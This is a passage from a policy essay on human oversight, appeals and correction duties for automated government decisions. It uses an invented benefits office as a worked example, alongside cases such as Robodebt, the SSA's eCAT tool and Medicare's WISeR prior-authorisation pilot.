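None of the six sets of rules in the table expressly requires an organisation to find and reopen every past decision affected by a known fault. Regulators and courts can sometimes order this, and an official may have a general duty to apply benefits law correctly. But under these rules alone, the invented office could correct 240 refusals on appeal, fix the calculation and leave the other wrongful refusals in place.

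The record-keeping rules have the same gap. The AI Act requires organisations to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months. The analyst in the benefits office had to search a full year of refusals. If the office had deleted its logs after six months and had no other record of the payment dates, she could have found only about half of the affected claims.

Fines do not compensate the people harmed either. The penalty on Uber will not go to the drivers. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped them, is preparing a class action for compensation, but any money would come at least four years after the deactivations at issue. Robodebt's victims also needed a separate lawsuit to get more than their own money back.

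Australia, where the case for a duty to repair is perhaps strongest, has been slow to legislate. After the Robodebt inquiry, the government agreed to consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them, as iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reports. The inquiry wanted a clear path to review, plain explanations on departments' websites, and public access to business rules and algorithms for experts to examine. The Attorney-General's Department consulted on a framework in late 2024. Separately, a privacy amendment will require organisations to describe significant automated decisions in their privacy policies from 10 December 2026.

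Under the amendment, Robodebt's recipients could have learned from the policy that software was involved, but not that averaging was unlawful. The department would not have had to reopen anyone's debt. Carney's complaint that Australia's reforms neglect systemic harm therefore still seems fair.

### The case that the duties cost too much

Critics argue first that these duties take money and staff away from the service. Reviewing every claim for ten minutes would occupy eleven caseworkers in the invented office, and if they catch few errors, the office might help more people by spending the salary money on better data. Small organisations also have to pay for assessments and legal advice, while a large company can spread that cost over millions of decisions.

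The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and benefits, until December 2027. In 2024, Colorado passed a broad AI law that required companies to assess high-risk systems every year and offer people an appeal, with human review where feasible. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations, and legislators later delayed its start from February to June 2026. They kept debating whether to narrow it, so the 2024 text may not describe what Colorado requires today.

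South Africa's Treasury made the cost argument on a much larger scale, telling the appeal court that expanding the grant as ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year. Most of that would go to people in need, not to staff who review applications. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) cites a government estimate that the target group was about 18.3 million people. Paying all of them R370 a month would cost about R81 billion a year, compared with R40 billion for the nine million people approved in mid-2026. The rest of the Treasury's figure presumably reflects the court's order to raise both the grant and the income limit.

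If a government cannot afford a benefit for everyone it has declared eligible, it can openly lower the payment or narrow the criteria, and voters and courts can judge that choice. Rejecting eligible people through a faulty check saves the same money, but no one has to defend it. The cost of paying people what the law promises them is therefore a poor argument against accurate decisions or a proper appeal, though the cost of hiring appeals officers is a legitimate one.

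### The case that the duties are too vague

Companies also complain, with more justification, that they can't tell in advance what "meaningful" review requires. The Dutch authority was still consulting on the meaning of human intervention in 2025, seven years after the GDPR took effect and three years after the end of the conduct for which it fined Uber. None of the six sets of rules specifies how long a review should take, how many cases one person may handle, or what share of errors reviewers should catch. M-25-21 calls for agencies to train and assess the people who operate high-impact AI but sets no pass mark.

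The vagueness matters less in extreme cases. If the authority is right that nobody looked at the drivers' cases, Uber could have known from the 2017 guidance that it was taking a risk. The uncertainty is greatest for organisations whose reviewers have some time and some authority, as those in most benefits offices probably do.

More precise rules can also cause problems. A legal minimum of ten minutes per claim would waste time on simple awards and might be too short for a complicated refusal, and a caseworker could comply by leaving the file open while doing something else. The AI Act contains one exact staffing rule. When police or others use AI to identify a person remotely from biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match, with some exceptions. It is easy to count two confirmations, but the second person adds little if she sees the same poor photograph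 and knows what her colleague concluded.

A legislator could instead require organisations to measure how well their reviewers catch errors without adding new ones. In the invented office, reviewing 200 wrong and 800 correct test claims a year, at ten minutes a claim, would take caseworkers about 167 hours, or 1% of the time they spend on reviews. The office would also need someone to design the test claims and keep them out of the payment system. The law need not set the same pass mark for every office, since the number of corrections that makes review worthwhile depends on the software's error rate. It could require each office to publish how often its reviewers correct wrong decisions and how often they change correct ones, and to show that they correct more errors than they add.

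A duty to reopen past decisions could be similarly specific, applying once an organisation knows the cause of an error and can identify the affected people from its own records, with an exception for trivial amounts. Reopening the decisions affected by the wage-matching fault would take one caseworker about nine months. The law would also have to require organisations to keep the necessary records, because otherwise an office could avoid the work by deleting the payment dates.

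## How the parts depend on one another

The invented benefits office could trace its wage-matching fault only because appeals officers had recorded specific causes and an analyst had the pay dates. It could then act on the fault because a manager could take the affected claims away from the software. If any one of these had been missing, most of the wrongful refusals would probably have stayed in place.

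Overrides could have revealed the fault sooner than appeals did. After caseworkers reviewed the system's outputs, 1,800 wrongful refusals caused by the fault remained. If caseworkers caught 40% of the fault's errors, as they did with errors in general, the fault caused 3,000 wrong outputs and caseworkers overrode 1,200 of them. That is more than eight times the 144 successful appeals, but the analyst can use those overrides only if caseworkers record why they disagreed.

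If caseworkers correct the software's errors without recording the corrections, their review can hide a fault in the software. If they caught 70% of 3,000 wrongful refusals, the remaining 900 would lead to only about 72 successful appeals. An office that monitored only its appeals would think the software had improved.

Someone also needs the power to act on what the analyst finds. The tribunal members who rejected Robodebt's averaging could set aside only the debt under appeal. In the invented office, a manager who has promised savings from the software has a reason to wait for more evidence before pausing it. If the office sets an error limit before launch, he will find it harder to delay.

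### Software that shapes the record

Even a complete record can mislead if the software controls what staff can write in it. The US Social Security Administration requires the examiners who first decide disability claims to use the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool (eCAT). *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026) describes how its screens take the examiner through the five steps that the regulations prescribe. The program turns the examiner's answers into a standard explanation of the decision, which becomes a key part of the record for judges who later review the claim.

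Talbert, a data scientist, argues that eCAT, the software examiners use, can limit what judges can question. If the screens make a lawful line of reasoning hard for an examiner to pursue, it won't appear in the explanation, and a judge can't tell whether the examiner rejected it or never had the option. In one update, the agency changed the software, but not the regulation, to stop examiners from inadvertently basing decisions on a particular rule.

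That update may only have prevented mistakes, and Talbert doesn't show how many claimants got a different decision because of eCAT's design. Standard screens can also help an appeal by making every examiner address every step. His stronger example is from immigration enforcement, where the authorities removed "release" from the recommendations their risk-assessment software could make. A study he cites estimated that this halved releases.

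Talbert wants agencies to disclose the design features that steer decisions, and to consider consulting the public before making changes that substantially affect reasoning or results. Suppose the invented office's software offers three reasons for a refusal: income, savings and residence. A caseworker who doubts the wage figure but lacks the authority to override it has to choose "income", and the appeals officer sees no sign of her doubt. The office could also take the simpler precaution of adding a box for other comments, where she could tell him about it.

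### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Managers who expect caseworkers to catch errors may launch software they would otherwise have rejected. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other documents, and argues that many public policies encourage this. Some policies restrict decisions made solely by software, some stress that staff are free to disagree with it, and others call for "meaningful" human involvement.

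His argument runs as follows.

1. Most research suggests that people can't reliably do what these policies expect. They follow bad advice, override good advice and give extra weight to whatever the software emphasises.
2. The policies therefore make flawed software look safe without making it safe. An agency can praise the software's accuracy and, when someone objects, point to the person who checks it.
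3. If the software then causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame that person, although they chose the software and she did not.

Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial-recognition match. The police chief blamed "a horrible investigation" instead of the software. Green argues that the chief and the vendors were more responsible than the detectives, because they had chosen a system that the chief said was wrong 96% of the time.

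Green also finds a contradiction in the Wisconsin ruling that upheld the use of a risk score in Eric Loomis's sentencing. The court was reassured that the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score. But a risk score is only worth using if it changes some sentences, and then it has to be good enough to justify those changes.

Green would require agencies to justify their use of software before launch. An agency would first have to show that software suits the decision at all. He would ban some uses outright, such as facial recognition by police. For the rest, software should play a smaller role when the decision needs more individual discretion and when the software's results in rigorous public tests are less convincing. If the agency wants staff to oversee the software, it would also have to show through experiments that they can, testing laypeople first and then the staff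 themselves. It would then publish its justification and seek approval from the public or an elected body, such as a city council. After launch, it would keep monitoring how staff use the system.

One reply is that people sometimes oversee software well. Allegheny's call workers corrected many faulty scores, and in the later Colorado trial, children came to less harm when social workers could see a score. Green allows for such results, calling the possible improvement an open empirical question. The Colorado trial also supports his demand for evidence, because the agency could not have known about the benefit without running the trial.

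However, his laboratory tests could mislead an agency. An experiment with laypeople might have lacked the group discussion and the knowledge of the new allegation that may have helped the Colorado teams, and the agency might then have rejected a useful tool. An agency therefore also needs a small trial on real cases, like Amsterdam's pilot of Smart Check, which means using the software before there is full evidence that it works.

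Green's proposal also puts the burden of proof on the software and not on current practice. If caseworkers in the invented office would get 8,000 claims a year wrong without the software and 4,900 with it, waiting a year for approval would lead to 3,100 more wrong decisions. Green points out that an agency that rejects an algorithm can still reform in other ways, but those reforms also take time and may fail.

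None of these replies justifies assuming that review works. The caseworkers in the invented office only reduce 5,000 errors to 4,900, so their review does little to make unacceptable software acceptable.

### The balance in Mathews v. Eldridge

A safeguard that works may still cost more than it is worth. American courts often approach this question with a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), which concerned the same disability benefits that examiners now assess with eCAT. The Social Security Administration had stopped George Eldridge's payments after reviewing written medical evidence, and he argued that he should have had a hearing first. The Supreme Court weighed three factors:

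- the private interest, meaning what the person could lose and for how long;
- the risk that the existing procedure produces a wrong decision, and how much an extra safeguard would probably reduce that risk;
- the public interest, including the money and staff time that the safeguard would take.

Eldridge lost. The Court thought that cases based on doctors' reports could suitably be decided on paper, and that disabled workers were less likely than welfare recipients to depend entirely on their benefits. Eldridge could also have a hearing later and receive back pay if he won, although a decision took more than a year.

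The two sides disagreed about how often the agency made mistakes. The reversal rate ranged from 3.3% to 58.6%, depending on which decisions one counted, but neither figure measured the error rate. The Court remarked that bare statistics rarely settle whether a process is fair.

A safeguard's value also depends on the other safeguards in place. Suppose the invented office considers making a ten-minute phone call before each of its 20,000 refusals, and the calls would expose a third of the 3,000 wrongful ones. The calls would take 3,333 hours, or 3.3 hours for each wrongful refusal prevented. If the vendor fixes the wage-matching fault first, 1,200 of the remaining 18,200 refusals are wrongful. If the calls still expose a third of these, they take 7.6 hours for each one prevented.

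The Court judged the risk of error across typical cases, not rare exceptions. That works reasonably well if errors are scattered, but software can concentrate them in one group. In the invented office, 15% of all refusals are wrong, compared with 75% of the 2,400 refusals that involve two payments from one employer. The overall rate alone would not show that this group most needs an extra check.

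### What an hour of staff time achieves

The next table compares three uses of staff time in the invented office, using the earlier error counts. In it, a review takes five minutes, an appeal takes three hours and reopening a claim takes 30 minutes.

| Work | Hours | Net errors removed | Hours per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing 100,000 outputs | 8,333 | 100 | 83 |
| Deciding 640 appeals | 1,920 | 223 | 8.6 |
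| Reopening 1,656 wrongful refusals | 828, plus finding the fault | 1,656 | 0.5 or more |

The 828 hours for reopening are a minimum, because caseworkers would also have to check the 600 refusals that fit the pattern but are correct, which would take another 300 hours. Even if the analyst also needed 400 hours to find the fault, the office would spend less than an hour per corrected refusal.

The office still shouldn't assign all its staff to reopening claims. The analyst found the fault by looking at successful appeals, so the 1,656 corrections were partly due to appeals. In addition, reopening claims helps only where many errors share a cause.

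Review takes so many hours per error removed in this example because the caseworkers do it badly. If they detected 70% of wrong outputs and wrongly changed only 0.5% of correct ones, they would correct 3,500 errors and add 475, a net reduction of 3,025, with 2.8 hours of review for each error removed. To achieve this, they would need better evidence, such as pay dates on the screen, or better training. A memo urging them to challenge the software more often would not be enough. Even if the improvements doubled the time per review, each error removed would take 5.5 hours, still less than an appeal takes.

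After the vendor fixes the wage-matching fault, the software still produces 2,000 wrong outputs a year. The office would then make 3,160 wrong decisions a year with the original caseworkers and 1,090 with the better ones. An office that repairs its software should therefore measure its reviewers' performance again.

The comparison treats all errors as equally bad, although review can prevent a wrongful refusal before the claimant misses her rent, while after an appeal or a reopened claim she gets the money months later. It also leaves out the time claimants spend on appeals, the vendor's charges and the cost of keeping records. It gives no value to being heard, which many people would consider the hotel cleaner's right even if the hearing changed nothing. All the rates are invented, so a real office might find that appeals are its cheapest way to correct errors.

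### Medicare's WISeR programme

WISeR, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction programme, is a large system that outsiders can assess while it is still new. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began checking certain treatments in traditional Medicare in six states. The treatments include epidural injections for back pain, nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. One company in each state assesses requests with AI and its own clinicians. Doctors can ask for approval in advance, or treat the patient and have the company review the claim before Medicare pays. The programme is a test that will run until the end of 2031.

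CMS has a plausible reason to check some of these treatments. Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care* cites KFF's finding that average spending per skin-substitute service rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024. Skin substitutes made up 83% of spending on the covered services, so the case for checking epidural injections is weaker.

The evidence for using AI was weaker. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) called it "nascent". According to CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*, CMS launched WISeR about seven months after announcing it, and some contractors were still adding features in the spring. By Green's standard, the launch was too early. CMS can reply that it is testing the model in six states to get the evidence, but the errors are already affecting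 patients.

#### How contractors earn money

CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) explains the payment for refusing a request. The dollar amounts below are invented.

1. CMS takes the average Medicare spending on the treatment in that area, say $10,000.
2. It subtracts the share of such claims that Medicare already refused as medically unnecessary in 2025. If that was 3%, $9,700 remains.
3. The contractor gets 25% of this, or $2,425.
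4. A poor quality score reduces the payment by at most 10%, to about $2,183.

The contractor earns nothing for approving a request. It also earns nothing if it first denies the request but approves it when the doctor resubmits it within 120 days. If an appeal succeeds, CMS takes back the contractor's payment.

CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* argues that these rules discourage wrongful refusals. A contractor bears the cost of every resubmission but receives only one payment per patient and treatment. CMS also audits decisions and can withhold payment or end a contract. These are deterrents, but a contractor can keep the money from a wrongful refusal if the doctor gives up. In the invented example, if doctors successfully challenged half of all wrongful refusals, each one would still earn the contractor about $1,200 on average, before processing costs and penalties. The payment rules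 don't show that contractors refuse too much, but they create a financial reason to do so, which audits have to counteract.

#### Clinicians and appeals

In the CMS prior authorisation pilot, a clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal, but the software can approve requests on its own. This is sensible if wrongful refusals are the main worry, but it does little to catch wrong approvals. CMS normally expects a decision within three days, or two if the case is urgent, but its guide sets no minimum time for the clinician's review. Critics quoted in TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* fear that busy clinicians will defer to the AI.

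Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* cites a Washington Post report on early figures from Texas, where about 62% of requests were approved initially and 84% after a physician's review. If both percentages describe the same requests, the review reversed 22 of every 38 initial refusals. That would mean physicians were not simply accepting the first check's results, and that the check was either often wrong or often based on incomplete paperwork.

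Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like and discuss it with a clinician, but they can't formally appeal an advance refusal. To appeal, the doctor must warn the patient that Medicare may not pay, provide the treatment, bill Medicare and have the claim denied. A patient who can't risk the bill therefore has no formal appeal, and her case isn't counted in the appeal figures. In *Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers* (Fu, 2026), doctors in Washington state said that patients were waiting longer in pain.

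#### What the results show so far

The first independent results appeared in October 2026. Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that visits for epidural injections fell by 15.0% and visits for the other covered services by 19.5%, relative to their earlier levels. The researchers can't yet tell whether patients lost wasteful or necessary care. The fall may include patients whose doctors never submitted a request, so it doesn't measure how many requests contractors refused.

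CMS plans its own comparison with similar areas, including spending on substitute treatments and measures of quality. That should show more than the number of treatments avoided, but the public had little information in the meantime. *31 House Democrats press CMS on Medicare prior authorization pilot*, from Becker's, reports that members of the House of Representatives complained in June 2026 that CMS had not released comprehensive data. The table lists information they requested, partly listed in a letter from the Office of Rep. Suzan DelBene (2026), and gaps in CMS's own documents.

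| Part | Not public as of June 2026 | What it would help to show |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Findings of the first audit | How often refusals break Medicare's rules |
| Clinician review | Time per refusal, and how often clinicians disagree with the software | Whether clinicians really decide |
| Appeals | Full counts of refusals, dismissals, appeals and reversals | How many refusals nobody challenged |
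| Correction | Whether CMS looks for other patients affected by a known fault | Whether patients who didn't appeal get help |

Approval rates will be hard to interpret even once CMS publishes them, because they depend on which doctors are exempt. Contractors must exempt doctors whose requests they approve at least 90% of the time, and may set a lower threshold. Washington's contractor chose 80%, according to Virtix Health's *WISeR Model* (2026). Suppose half of all requests come from doctors with a 95% approval rate and half from doctors with a 65% rate, so the overall rate is 80%. Once the first group is exempt, the published rate falls to 65%, even though the contractor is no stricter.

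CMS seems to monitor its contractors. Within three months, it asked at least four of the six for information or corrective action plans over delays, technical failures and poor communication with doctors, according to TechTarget's report on records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained through a lawsuit. To estimate how many refusals are wrong, CMS could ask independent physicians to re-examine a random sample, as federal inspectors did for Medicare Advantage.

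If such a check found that one contractor had misread the rule for nerve stimulators, CMS could demand a correction, withhold payment or end the contract. But CMS's guide has no procedure for finding other patients the contractor refused for the same reason. The contractors' agreements, which take precedence over the guide, may contain one. Otherwise, those patients would have to rely on their doctors to try again.
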